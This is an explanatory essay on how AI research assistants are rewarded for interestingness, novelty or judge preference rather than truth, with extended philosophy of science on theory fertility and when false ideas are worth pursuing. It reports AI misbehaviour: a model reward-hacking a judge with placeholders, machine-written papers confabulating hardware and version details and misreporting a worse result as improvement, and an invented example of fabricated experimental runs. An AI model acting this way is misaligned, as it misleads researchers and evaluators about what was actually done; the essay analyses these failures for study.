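# Rewarding AI research assistants for interestingness versus truth

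## What does it mean to reward a research assistant for being interesting?

An AI research assistant is a system that proposes, tests or reports scientific ideas, alone or with people. Most current ones run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into finding ideas, assessing their novelty and significance, analysing theories, conducting experiments, and running the whole process automatically. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), written for the British funding agency ARIA, describes a small working example called Albert. One component explores a simulated world with the instruments available there. Another proposes competing hypotheses and experiments to test them, a "director" picks the hypothesis most useful to test next, and a "technician" runs the experiment.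 The loop repeats until the director submits a theory.

AI research assistants produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, so developers need a way to choose among them. Checking whether an idea is true usually takes an experiment, while a reader or another model can judge whether it is interesting in a few seconds. Interestingness here means how strongly an idea draws a given observer's attention or effort, whether or not the idea is true. Developers usually reward related qualities, such as novelty, originality, predicted impact or a judge's preference, rather than interestingness by name. An idea can score well on all of these and still be false or rest on evidence that does not exist.

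### One question, four answers

Suppose a laboratory asks its assistant why a stored enzyme loses activity every summer. In this invented case, the loss has only two causes. Warmth degrades the enzyme directly, and it also makes the plastic tubes leach a compound that blocks the enzyme. The assistant might give any of the following answers.

| Answer | What the assistant submits | Claim true? | Account of the evidence true? |
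|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | The enzyme breaks down faster in a warm room, as published stability data show. | Yes | Yes |
| Tubes | Warm plastic leaches a compound that blocks the enzyme. Samples in glass, which the assistant tested, keep more activity. | Yes | Yes |
| Mould | Perhaps mould spores from the summer ventilation destroy the enzyme. Nobody has tested this. Sealing samples under filtered air would. | No | Yes |
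| Daylight | Long summer days break the enzyme down. In twelve paired runs, shaded samples kept 40 per cent more activity. (No such runs took place.) | No | No |

The heat answer is true but dull, because any biochemist would have guessed it. The other three would all interest a biochemist, and a score for interestingness measures only that. If a judge gives the heat answer 2 out of 10 and each of the others 8, no threshold on the score will keep the tubes answer and reject the daylight answer. The daylight answer may even score higher than the mould answer, since twelve runs look more finished than a "perhaps". Adding marks for novelty and feasibility does not help much, because all three ideas are unfamiliar and cheap to test.

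Checking only for truth would separate the tubes from the mould and the daylight, but it would not distinguish the mould from the daylight. That requires also checking whether the assistant did what it reports having done.

### Telling the terms apart

Novelty is how far an idea differs from what people already know or have proposed, so it depends on the comparison set. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) distinguishes novelty relative to the scientific literature from originality in the sense of rarity, or how seldom the same model produces the idea again from the same prompt. To estimate rarity, a language model sorts a batch of *n* candidates into groups, each expressing one idea. An idea's estimated probability is the size of its group divided by *n*. An idea that appears twice in fifty candidates has an estimated probability of 0.04, but everyone in the field may already know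 it.

Surprise is how improbable a result was under the observer's earlier beliefs, or how much it changes those beliefs. The probability an observer gives a claim before seeing new evidence is called a prior probability, or prior. If the laboratory's biochemist gave the tube explanation a prior of 2 per cent, the glass-tube result is a large surprise. A novel result isn't always surprising. Storing this enzyme at exactly 23.7 degrees may be new, for example, but the result won't surprise anyone. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* also has a model score something close to a prior, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that earlier experience strongly suggests a proposed method will succeed, though a low score does not make the idea false.

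Fertility, or fruitfulness, is a theory's capacity to lead to better theories, new results or new predictions, and philosophers of science often list it among the virtues of a good theory. Unlike interest, which is an observer's immediate reaction, fertility shows in what the work later produces. The mould answer could be fertile even if it is wrong. If the laboratory seals its samples under filtered air and the activity still falls, the cause is probably inside the tube or in the temperature, and trying glass tubes is an obvious next step. The daylight answer seems less fertile, because a laboratory that believed it would buy blinds rather than run another test.

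A claim is true when the world is as the claim describes it. A conjecture is a claim presented as untested and in need of checking, and it may turn out to be true or false. A confabulation is a fluent claim that a system presents as fact, evidence or a result without any basis in what it read or did. For example, one machine-written paper in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists V100 graphics processors as the hardware for its experiments. The system had no way of knowing the hardware, which was in fact H100s. The same paper gives a version number for a software library that the system never looked up. That number would be a confabulation even if it were correct, because the system had no basis for it.

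Two measures of truthfulness recur in this literature, precision and calibration. Precision is the share of a system's claims that are true. The four answers above have a precision of one half, and deleting the mould answer raises it to two thirds, although the laboratory loses a useful experiment. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If an assistant gives each of a hundred claims a 20 per cent chance, about twenty should be true. An assistant can therefore offer the mould answer at 10 per cent, be wrong, and remain well calibrated. If an observer's priors are well calibrated, about 98 in every 100 claims with a prior of 2 per cent are false, so a reward for sounding improbable favours claims that are mostly false.

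### The training signal

A preference for interesting ideas has its deepest effect when it is part of the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For research ideas, the scorer is commonly an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks another model's output.

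Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained two open models this way to write research proposals, starting from the titles of 4,414 grants by the US National Science Foundation. The reward is a plain average of three scores:

R = (precedence + feasibility + relevance) / 3

Precedence measures distance from prior work. Precedence and relevance are averaged over the separate ideas in a proposal, while feasibility is the lowest score among the experimental plans, because one unworkable phase can ruin the rest. Truth has no term of its own because the proposals cover years of work, and nobody can verify their central ideas when the model writes them. Feasibility provides some restraint, but it measures whether the plan is credible and specific, and a good plan for testing the mould answer is both. Kargupta and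 colleagues report that training raised originality by 66.2 points and predicted impact by up to 32 points over the untrained model. These are forecasts about proposals and aren't based on experiments.

Training against a judge can also lead to reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing what it was meant to measure. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when a judge that could see the abstract of an accepted paper found that the model's idea matched it. The model began to output placeholders instead of ideas. The judge filled in the missing idea, found that it matched the abstract, and rewarded the model. This first judge had a precision of 0.85 on 177 examples labelled by experts, so 15 per cent of the ideas it rewarded there should not have been rewarded. A redesigned panel of models reached a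 precision of 1.00 on the same examples.

### The ranking of candidate ideas

A system can favour interesting ideas without being trained to, through the way it chooses which ideas to pursue. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university partners, does this explicitly. Lu and colleagues describe a prompt that gives a language model an archive of its earlier ideas and asks for an interesting new research direction. The model writes a description and an experimental plan, then rates its own idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas that the model judges too close to published work. In one set of runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, judged 49 of its 51 ideas novel.

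One of those ideas was to split a denoising network into two branches, one for global structure and one for local detail. The model gave it 9 for interestingness, 8 for novelty and 8 for feasibility. The system then ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which its own automated reviewer scored 5 overall and recommended rejecting. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, average about 6. Lu and colleagues point to over-estimation in the model's scores, though the gap does not measure it exactly because rating an idea is different from rating a finished paper. They also doubt the paper's explanation of why the method worked. The paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 on one dataset as an improvement.

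Those models are long out of date, but the scoring scheme is still in use. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (November 2026) runs The AI Scientist as a baseline and keeps its fields for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, used a later version of The AI Scientist to generate three manuscripts, which they submitted to a conference workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Human reviewers scored one manuscript above the acceptance threshold. It reported a negative result, which fit the workshop's focus on failed ideas.

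Google's AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses through a tournament instead of self-rating. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents built on the Gemini model that generate hypotheses, review them, compare them with one another and rework the winners. Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a win raises the rating, and a win over a stronger opponent raises it more. Under the usual formula, the expected score of A against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about three times in four. The system compares top-ranked hypotheses in simulated debates of several turns, which focus on novelty, correctness and testability, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn.

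Correctness therefore counts in this ranking, which makes it a better design than a score for interest alone. But a language model judges that correctness, and Gottweis and colleagues note that the Elo rating is not based on independent ground truth. A model's ratings can also depend heavily on what it can look up. When they gave the reviewing agent ideas that were already in print, it rated their novelty 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

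Oncologists chose five drugs from the system's thirty top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells in a dish. One of three further candidates, which had no earlier preclinical evidence for that disease, also inhibited them. The precisions were therefore 60 and 33 per cent, but the samples were far too small to generalise from, and experts had done some of the choosing.

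Other tournaments are further removed from truth. *EvoSci* (2026) shows a model two ideas, tells it that a top AI conference accepted one and rejected the other, and gives a point to the idea the model picks as the accepted one. This ranks ideas by the model's guess about what reviewers like.

### Benchmarks and users

Developers compare systems on benchmarks, so they end up building towards whatever the benchmarks measure. *SciDER* (2026) reports its progress on AI-Idea-Bench 2025, which measures novelty as distance from the existing literature, weighted by citations, and feasibility by how influential the cited references are. The daylight answer would lose no points on either measure for its imaginary runs, provided it cited well-known papers. The rubric in *Agentic-Ideation* (2026) is more relevant to truth because its feasibility score covers technical soundness and likelihood of success,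 but a human or model judge still has to estimate that likelihood from the text.

A benchmark can also check for true claims without penalising invented ones. Rowstron and Chadha placed Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules. They counted the rules it found and did not deduct points for false ones. They point out that a model which finds three rules and makes up two can get the same score as one that finds three and makes up none, although the first has a precision of 60 per cent and the second 100 per cent. They would like future versions to penalise false positives and score calibration.

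Finally, users reward what they like. *EvoScientist* (2026) reports that expert judges preferred its ideas for novelty in 82.5 per cent of comparisons and for feasibility in 64.2 per cent. For the co-scientist, Gottweis and colleagues had biomedical experts rank outputs on eleven research goals and rate them for novelty and impact, and they describe the results as subjective assessments. Scientists who use the system can also review its hypotheses, and it uses their reviews to evaluate and improve them. Expert approval is useful because experts often spot claims that cannot be right. But experts rate a claim when they read it, before it is tested, and an expert who has never heard of the twelve daylight runs has no particular reason to doubt that they happened.

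### Whitehead's remark

The classic defence of putting interest first comes from the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in *Process and Reality* (1929) that "it is more important that a proposition be interesting than that it be true", and added that truth matters because it adds to interest. *Interestingness* (1944), an essay in the journal *Philosophy*, is built around this remark and notes that Whitehead repeated it in *Adventures of Ideas* (1933). The essayist recalls a "sudden thrill" on first reading it.

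In the later book, Whitehead qualifies his remark by adding that "a true proposition is more apt to be interesting than a false one". MacTutor's *Quotations*, a University of St Andrews page, prints the qualification alongside the remark, which sounds like a licence to make things up when quoted alone. Whitehead also calls the remark almost a tautology, because by a proposition's importance he means its energy of operation, which is its effect on the experience of whoever entertains it.

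Whitehead also uses "proposition" in an unusual way. Logicians treat a proposition as something to judge true or false, but for him it is a possibility concerning particular things in the world, a "lure for feeling", and judging it is only one of the things a mind can do with it. He complained that logicians had discarded false propositions. Pando Populus' *That’s Interesting, But Is It True?* (2015) illustrates the point with someone who believes a rare bird is in a nearby tree and points excitedly at the branch. Even if the bird is a common one, the gesture succeeds if the other person looks up.

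That is a fair description of a conjecture, and it supports the mould answer, which is wrong but prompts someone to look. It doesn't support the daylight answer, which reports that someone has already looked. The qualification that true propositions are more apt to be interesting doesn't justify a score for interestingness either, because it describes only a tendency, and many falsehoods could still be interesting. The strength of the tendency depends on whose interest is being measured, and an LLM judge scoring a proposal may have little to go on but the text.

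## Is a theory's fertility valuable apart from its truth?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether fertility is a merit in its own right. Even a wrong idea, such as the mould answer, can be fertile. If fertility is a merit in itself, a judge could reward an assistant for fertile ideas without asking where they lead. If it matters only because it leads to better theories, the reward has to depend on whether the ideas produce them.

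### Kuhn's fruitfulness and McMullin's fertility

In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, listed five values that scientists use when they choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory, he wrote, should disclose "new phenomena or previously unnoted relationships among those already known". Kuhn thought this value especially important but wrote little about it. *The Fertility of Theories* (Segall, 2009) also quotes him as saying that scientists lean towards theories that promise the kind of success that brings rewards, because they know their choice of theory will affect their careers.

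In a 1976 essay, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished proven from untested fertility. Proven fertility is a theory's record of suggesting the right modifications when new evidence caused trouble or when researchers extended it to a new area. Untested fertility is the promise of more such modifications. Results that follow from a theory as it stands do not count. For example, Augustin Fresnel's theory of light implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a shadow, and experimenters found it. This was striking confirmation, but it did not require modifying the theory. Michael Keas, in a later classification of the virtues of theories, also treats fruitfulness as a virtue that shows only over time.

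For McMullin, a theory's proven fertility is valuable as evidence of its truth. He claimed that long-lived, successful theories have usually suggested the changes that kept them successful, and that this would be inexplicable unless the theories described the real structure of things at least roughly. He was defending scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true even about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. Segall stresses that the argument starts from a historical claim, since science might instead have moved from one unrelated theory to the next.

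### The lottery ticket

Nolan (1999) argues in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?* that fertility has no basic value of its own. For untested fertility, the argument is as follows.

1. Saying more is a different merit. A theory that covers more phenomena, or covers them in more detail, is comprehensive, and comprehensiveness is already on the usual list of virtues. Kuhn's definition of fruitfulness largely describes this.
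2. Raising problems is no merit. Suppose two theories are equal except that one faces many more problems and will probably need extensive revision. That is hardly a reason to prefer it. Nolan compares the idea to a school report that offers "Much room for improvement" as high praise.
3. Giving scientists something to do is only a practical attraction. It may explain why a theory gets attention, but so may a theory's power to bring in research funds or make its author notorious.
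4. What people prize in a fertile theory is the prospect of improvement. Its later versions should make new predictions that are correct, cover more ground or unify what looked separate. A theory that keeps changing while it becomes more glaringly wrong is not fertile.
5. A prospect of improvement takes its value from the improvement. A lottery ticket is worth having for the chance of a prize, and untested fertility is worth having in the same way.

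For Nolan, a fertile theory can still be worth pursuing even if it is false, because it may lead to a successor that corrects it. How much it is worth depends on how likely it is to lead to valuable results and how valuable those results would be. Interestingness belongs with the practical attractions in the third step, because it can draw people to a theory without making such results more likely.

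Judging how fertile a theory will be is useful only if it is easier than developing the theory to find out. Nolan thinks that researchers can make such judgements with some accuracy, and that they have to, because they cannot pursue every line of inquiry. He leaves open how they do it, but he rejects the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's suggestion that fertility follows from simplicity and familiarity. Quantum theory was very unfamiliar at first but proved enormously fertile, and many folk theories are simple and familiar but not fertile.

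### Why a past record might count

The hope of future discoveries cannot explain why a theory's past fertility should count in its favour, because the discoveries it led to have already been made. Suppose a theory is in its third version, after researchers changed the first to fit an awkward result and the second to cover a new area. A new rival fits all the evidence equally well. McMullin would still prefer the older theory, which looks to many people like giving weight to an accident of history.

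Nolan's explanation relies on novel confirmation. Many philosophers hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if it was found after the theory was proposed, or if the theory's author did not use it in building the theory, since anyone can adjust a theory to fit known results. The third version may have little novel confirmation itself, but the general idea behind all three versions dates from the first, so the later evidence is novel for that idea. The rival's general idea, however, came after the evidence. For example, John Dalton's specific atomic theory of gases was false, but the general idea that atoms or molecules explain the behaviour of gases gained support as one version replaced another.

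The explanation holds only if the timing of evidence matters. Some philosophers deny that it does, and Nolan thinks that if they are right, proven fertility should not count either. He also restricts which improvements can count as evidence, since descending from wide-ranging theories does not make a theory more likely to be correct.

Segall replies that general ideas rarely contain the discoveries that Nolan must credit to them. The theory of gases is a favourable case for Nolan, because anyone who believes in molecules could anticipate the corrections to its simplest law. That law is PV = RT, where P is pressure, V is volume, T is absolute temperature and R is a constant. Allowing for the size of the molecules gives P(V − b) = RT, and allowing for the attraction between them as well gives (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

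Segall's counterexample is work-hardening, which is why a blacksmith has to reheat a horseshoe after hammering it for a while. In 1934 the physicist G. I. Taylor proposed that metals deform through the movement of dislocations, line-shaped faults in the crystal, and harden as these faults multiply. He had no mechanism for how they multiply, and Frank and Read supplied one in 1950. Later researchers added barriers that form where dislocations meet, and a law about the effect of temperature that came from experiments meant to settle a dispute between rival theories. Electron microscopes then revealed dense pairs of dislocations that no theory had predicted. Each step came from the detailed theory and experiments of the time, and hardly any of it was implied by the bare idea that dislocations make metals deform.

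Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, adds a logical objection. Evidence that comes after an idea counts as a successful prediction only if the idea predicted it. The awkward results would not have been awkward if the general idea had predicted them. Nolan also sets no limit on how general the idea may be. The claim that unobservable things exist is older than modern chemistry, so on Nolan's account every chemical success involving atoms would count as novel confirmation of it.

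Nolan could answer that a general idea predicts only that some repair will succeed, not which one. He does say that we should expect theories on the right track to survive. But when such a loose prediction comes true, it gives the idea little support. Segall and Schindler therefore seriously weaken his account of proven fertility, though they don't undermine the lottery-ticket argument. Segall calls Nolan's point about untested fertility valid, and McMullin himself did not treat untested fertility as a sign of truth.

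### The Bohr–Sommerfeld atom

Schindler also complains that Nolan overlooks McMullin's own reason for valuing proven fertility. A change is ad hoc if its only justification is that it makes a theory fit an awkward result. McMullin thought good theories avoid such changes through de-idealisation, which means replacing a deliberate simplification with something more realistic. If removing simplifications keeps bringing a model into line with the evidence, the model probably had the basic structure right.

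His favourite example was the model of the atom that Niels Bohr published in 1913 and Arnold Sommerfeld later developed. In Bohr's version, electrons circle a nucleus only in certain orbits, and an atom emits light of a definite frequency when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. These frequencies appear as lines in the atom's spectrum.

Bohr at first treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and therefore fixed. He attributed some puzzling spectral lines, which others had assigned to hydrogen, to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. An experiment in 1913 produced the lines without hydrogen, as he expected, but the measured frequencies differed slightly from his predictions. With fixed nuclei, the helium frequencies should be exactly 4 times the corresponding hydrogen ones. If an electron of mass m and a nucleus of mass M both move around their common centre of mass,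 each frequency falls by a factor of 1 + m/M. Hydrogen has the lighter nucleus, so its frequencies fall more and the ratio rises to about 4.0016. This correction removed most of the discrepancy.

Schindler objects that Bohr's move to helium only applied the model to another element, without removing a simplification. That is fair, but the correction for the mass of the nucleus removed the assumption that nuclei are infinitely heavy, which nobody believed. His conclusion that none of the stages supports McMullin therefore seems too strong.

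He is more persuasive about elliptical orbits. Some hydrogen lines turn out, on close inspection, to be pairs. To explain them, Sommerfeld added a second whole number, n′, to Bohr's n. The eccentricity ε, which measures how stretched an orbit is, then follows from

1 − ε² = n² / (n + n′)²

The energy depends only on the sum n + n′. With n = 2 and n′ = 0 the orbit is a circle, and with n = 1 and n′ = 1 it is an ellipse with an eccentricity of about 0.87, but both have the same energy. Ellipses alone therefore add no new spectral lines. Sommerfeld next applied the theory of relativity, in which an electron's mass varies with its speed. This separates the two energies slightly and splits the single line into a pair.

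McMullin regarded Bohr's circular orbits as a simplification, because bodies under an inverse-square force normally move in ellipses. Schindler answers that Sommerfeld kept the circular orbits and even treated them as the most probable, and that neither he nor Bohr described the change as removing a simplification. They wanted to fit the pairs of spectral lines. Keeping the circular orbits proves little, since a physicist can lift a restriction to circles and still allow them. A harder objection for McMullin is that Bohr's orbits already broke the laws of classical physics, so classical expectations were a poor guide to which corrections the model needed.

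Electron spin fits McMullin's account worst. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed it in 1925 to explain how some spectral lines split in a magnetic field. McMullin admitted that the original model gave no reason to expect spin, so nobody had left it out to simplify the model. Taken literally, spin also implied that the electron's surface moved faster than light.

Novel predictions do not explain the model's appeal either. Sommerfeld introduced elliptical orbits to fit spectral lines that physicists already knew about. He later correctly predicted the fine detail of helium's spectrum, but Einstein called his work a revelation in February 1916, before that prediction was confirmed. Schindler takes this as a case of fertility without novel prediction, since physicists admired the repairs for their own sake.

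He contrasts them with a repair that physicists disliked. The kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, predicts that the ratio of a gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume is γ = (2 + f)/f, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. A two-atom molecule can travel in three directions and rotate in two. Its spectrum suggested that it also vibrates, which makes f = 6 and γ = 1.33, but measurements gave about 1.4. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann dropped the vibration, which makes f = 5 and γ = 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell and others found this physically implausible because they thought the spectra required vibration.

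Quantum mechanics later vindicated Boltzmann, since vibration matters only at high temperatures, but it discarded the definite orbits of the Bohr–Sommerfeld model. Leading physicists had welcomed repairs to a model whose central idea was wrong and resisted a repair that was right. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they show that a false theory can be fertile and win expert approval.

Realists can reply that physics kept nuclei, electrons and discrete energy levels after abandoning the orbits. Vickers has re-examined the model's successes with helium and hydrogen, asking how the old theory's structure relates to its successor's. Segall defends McMullin against Nolan but doubts McMullin's realism because he finds no satisfactory account of what makes a whole theory approximately true.

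Schindler concludes that the Bohr model had some capacity for good repairs that the kinetic theory lacked in this instance, but he leaves open what that capacity is. He also suggests that fertility and novel prediction are both valuable because they guard against ad hoc changes. So he rejects Nolan's explanation but, like Nolan, derives the value of fertility from something else.

### Entertaining a theory without accepting it

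In *The Constitutive Values of Science* (1997), the philosopher Hugh Lacey lists fertility, which he calls fruitfulness, among the candidate standards for a good theory. To stay on the list, a standard must help to explain the choices that scientists have actually made, and someone must be able to defend its relevance to knowledge. Two years later he argued that fruitfulness does not belong on the list, because it bears on whether to entertain a theory provisionally and not on whether to accept it. A scientist can work on a theory without believing it, so a reason to work on it need not be a reason to believe it.

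Segall's discussion of experiments supports this view. He distinguishes McMullin's fertility, which consists in improving a theory, from a theory's capacity to suggest informative experiments. One theory in metallurgy gives the proportion of empty sites in a metal's crystal lattice at equilibrium, which rises with temperature. It implies that sudden cooling will leave a surplus of empty sites, which will tend to cluster, but it does not specify the shape of the clusters. The theory gave researchers reason to look for clusters once electron microscopes made this possible, and they found loops in some metals and tetrahedra in others, which nobody had predicted.

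That theory was well established, but Segall sees no reason why a false one could not suggest useful experiments too. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals gave off a substance called phlogiston when heated in air. Joseph Priestley thought the gas released by a metal in hydrochloric acid was phlogiston, so he predicted that it would turn a metal oxide back into metal. It did, although phlogiston does not exist and the gas was hydrogen. Segall finds it plausible that truer theories are better guides on the whole, but testing that would mean comparing, for example, the alchemists' results with what the same effort would have produced under a better theory.

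Lacey's position fits untested fertility well but proven fertility less well, because a long record of fertility may give some support to a general idea. Such a record gave some support to the atomic theory of gases, but not to the details of Dalton's version.

### Scoring a promise and scoring a record

A judge usually scores an AI assistant's idea before anyone has worked on it, so any marks for fertility are a forecast of what the idea will lead to. The predicted-impact scores that Kargupta and colleagues used are an example. Such forecasts may be good, but finding out requires following up the ideas and comparing the scores with the results.

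An evaluator can check what change or experiment an idea led to, what evidence prompted it, and whether the improvement survived later tests. Counting new hypotheses is not enough. In 2003 the psychologists Buss and Reeve defended evolutionary psychology with a long list of phenomena it had uncovered. Critics took the same abundance as a sign of sloppiness, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould had already called much of the field's speculation barren. Both sides agreed that the field produced hypotheses, but they disagreed over how many of them improved anyone's understanding.

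Segall points out that proven fertility also depends partly on how many scientists take an interest in a theory, how talented they are and what society needs. A promising theory in an obscure field may have no record of fertility simply because nobody developed it. An assistant that writes exciting proposals could therefore build a better record than one with equally good but duller ideas. Comparing the improvements from each idea with the effort people spent on it would correct for some of this.

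If the mould answer led the laboratory to try glass tubes, an evaluator could credit it for that test and still mark its claim as false. The evaluator would need the laboratory's own logs for this, because the assistant could invent a history of improvements just as it can invent twelve daylight runs.

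## When is an idea that is probably false worth pursuing?

The laboratory has to decide whether to test the mould explanation before it has led to any useful results. Its biochemist may think the explanation is almost certainly wrong and still order the filtered-air test. Whether this is sensible depends on what the laboratory could learn from the test, how likely each result is, and what resources the work would take.

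### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it "as if it were true", from pursuing it. Pursuing a theory means working on it, for example by making it more precise, applying it to new areas or testing its consequences. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) gives giving a drug to a volunteer as an example of a decision that requires acceptance, because people may get hurt if the theory behind it is wrong. Pursuit requires much less confidence. Laudan noted that scientists often work on theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals".

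He wanted to solve a puzzle that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had raised. A new theory has usually passed fewer tests than the established one. If scientists could rationally work only on the best-supported theory, nobody would develop a new one far enough for it to catch up. The puzzle disappears if the standards for deciding which theory to work on are different from the standards for judging which is best supported.

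Laudan thought it rational to pursue whichever line of research was solving problems fastest, even if it had solved fewer overall. Duerr and Fischer object in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) that the rate of progress depends partly on how many people are working on a theory. General relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, then revived. If a high rate of progress were necessary, the theory would not have been worth pursuing during those decades. Laudan's standard also can't be applied to an idea an AI assistant has just produced, because the idea has no rate of progress yet.

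### A formula for the value of pursuit

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested treating the choice as a matter of economy. Hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", he wrote, while checking each one takes time, energy and money. Later philosophers turned this into a calculation. Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, multiplies the gain in knowledge from each possible result by the probability of that result, and adds the products. If the possible results are that the idea is true and that it is false, subtracting the cost gives

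value = p × (gain if true) + (1 − p) × (gain if false) − cost

where p is the probability that the idea is true. Here are three invented ideas, each of which costs 3 to test.

| Idea | p | Gain if true | Gain if false | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 − 3 = 3.4 |
| Bold, and its failure teaches something | 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 4.4 |
| Bold, and its failure teaches nothing | 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −1 |

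The numbers are only illustrative. Fischer doubts that anyone can calculate exact gains in knowledge, but thinks the formula still helps with comparisons.

The bold idea with an informative failure is the best of the three, although it is false nine times out of ten. Nearly three quarters of its expected gain comes from the cases in which it is false. It would still beat the safe idea if its failure were worth 5 instead of 6. The bold idea with an uninformative failure, like Nolan's lottery ticket, has value only if it is true, and it would need at least a 0.15 probability of being true to be worth pursuing.

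The formula assumes that the test settles the question. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) builds on work by the philosopher Rune Nyrup and allows for a third outcome, in which the researchers remain undecided. It also lets the cost vary with the outcome, since an idea may be easy to confirm if it is true but hard to refute if it is false. According to the paper, even an idea known to be false can be worth pursuing if the work improves a modelling technique or a more plausible rival.

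### What invented evidence does to the sum

Suppose the assistant cites twelve experimental runs that never took place as support for the worst of the three ideas, and the reader therefore raises p from 0.1 to 0.6. The idea now seems worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 − 3 = 9, more than either of the others, but its real value is still −1. A laboratory that chooses it over the other bold idea loses 5.4 units of expected value.

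Fabricated runs distort an idea's estimated value by the change in p multiplied by the difference between the gain from success and the gain from failure. The same runs would add 10 to the idea whose failure teaches nothing, but only 7 to the one whose failure teaches something. Among ideas with equal gains from success, fabrication therefore adds the most to those whose failures teach the least.

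A reader has less reason to discount invented runs than an overstated probability, because the runs look like data and the probability is only the assistant's opinion. Both could mislead the laboratory, but invented runs may persuade it to accept the idea without testing it. If the laboratory does run the test and gets a negative result, it has to work out why its own runs disagree with the reported ones.

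### Experiments that cannot lose

If both results would be equally valuable, p drops out of the calculation. Fischer's main example is the search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s. Physicists disagreed about whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would find it. But calculations published in 1977 showed that, without the Higgs, the probability of certain collisions between particles called W bosons would rise with energy until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. So either a Higgs boson existed below a certain mass, or something else new had to happen at the energies the collider would reach. The collider found the Higgs in 2012.

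When either result of a test would be valuable, people who disagree about whether an idea is true can more easily agree that it is worth testing. Suppose finding the Higgs boson is worth 20 and ruling it out is worth 18. Before costs, a physicist who thinks the Higgs exists with probability 0.9 expects a gain of 19.8, and one who puts the probability at 0.1 expects 18.2. Inventing evidence for the Higgs would also do little to make the search look more worthwhile, since raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 adds only 1 to the expected gain.

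According to Fischer, the argument works only if researchers can carry out the experiment with reasonable effort, the theory behind the argument is plausible, and every possible result is worth knowing. The search for supersymmetry, a theory that gives each known particle a heavier partner, was less successful. Physicists had argued that these partners must be light enough for the collider to find, because otherwise the constants of particle physics would need implausibly fine adjustment, but the collider has produced no conclusive evidence of them. The theory's supporters revised the standard for fine adjustment several times instead of giving up the theory, and interest in it declined only gradually.

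An assistant can therefore exaggerate the gain from failure, just as it can exaggerate p. When it claims that its idea will be informative even if wrong, a reader should ask which belief people would have to give up if the result were negative.

### Gamow's diamond code

The physicist George Gamow's work on DNA is a good example of an informative failure. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and proteins are chains of twenty kinds of amino acids. In 1953 Gamow read James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the double helix and wondered how the bases specify the amino acids. He proposed that diamond-shaped holes run along the helix, and that the bases around each hole determine which amino acid fits into it. He counted twenty kinds of holes, one for each amino acid.

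The science writer Carl Zimmer calls Gamow's explanation of the genetic code "wildly wrong" but credits it with prompting other researchers to crack the code. According to ChemistryViews' *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Watson and Crick had not thought about the problem before Gamow, and started mainly because they did not think much of his solution.

The scheme's failure was informative because it ruled out so many amino acid sequences. Neighbouring holes shared bases, so each amino acid limited which ones could come next. The same is true of any code in which three bases specify an amino acid and each group of three starts one base after the previous group. Two neighbouring amino acids depend on four bases, which can form 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 sequences. But twenty amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, so at least 144 pairs could never occur.

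Biochemists could easily check such limits against insulin, because Frederick Sanger had recently worked out the order of its amino acids. Crick rejected Gamow's scheme in a note he circulated in 1955. In 1957 Sydney Brenner ruled out the whole family of overlapping codes like Gamow's by showing that known proteins contained too great a variety of neighbouring amino acids. In 1961 experiments by Crick, Brenner and two colleagues suggested that the bases are read in separate groups, probably of three.

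Crick's note also proposed an alternative to the holes, in which small adaptor molecules carry the amino acids to the genetic template, so the amino acids do not have to fit the template themselves. Biologists later found these adaptors, now known as transfer RNA. *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) describes Crick's proposal as a rare case of an abstract prediction about a complex biological system that proved correct.

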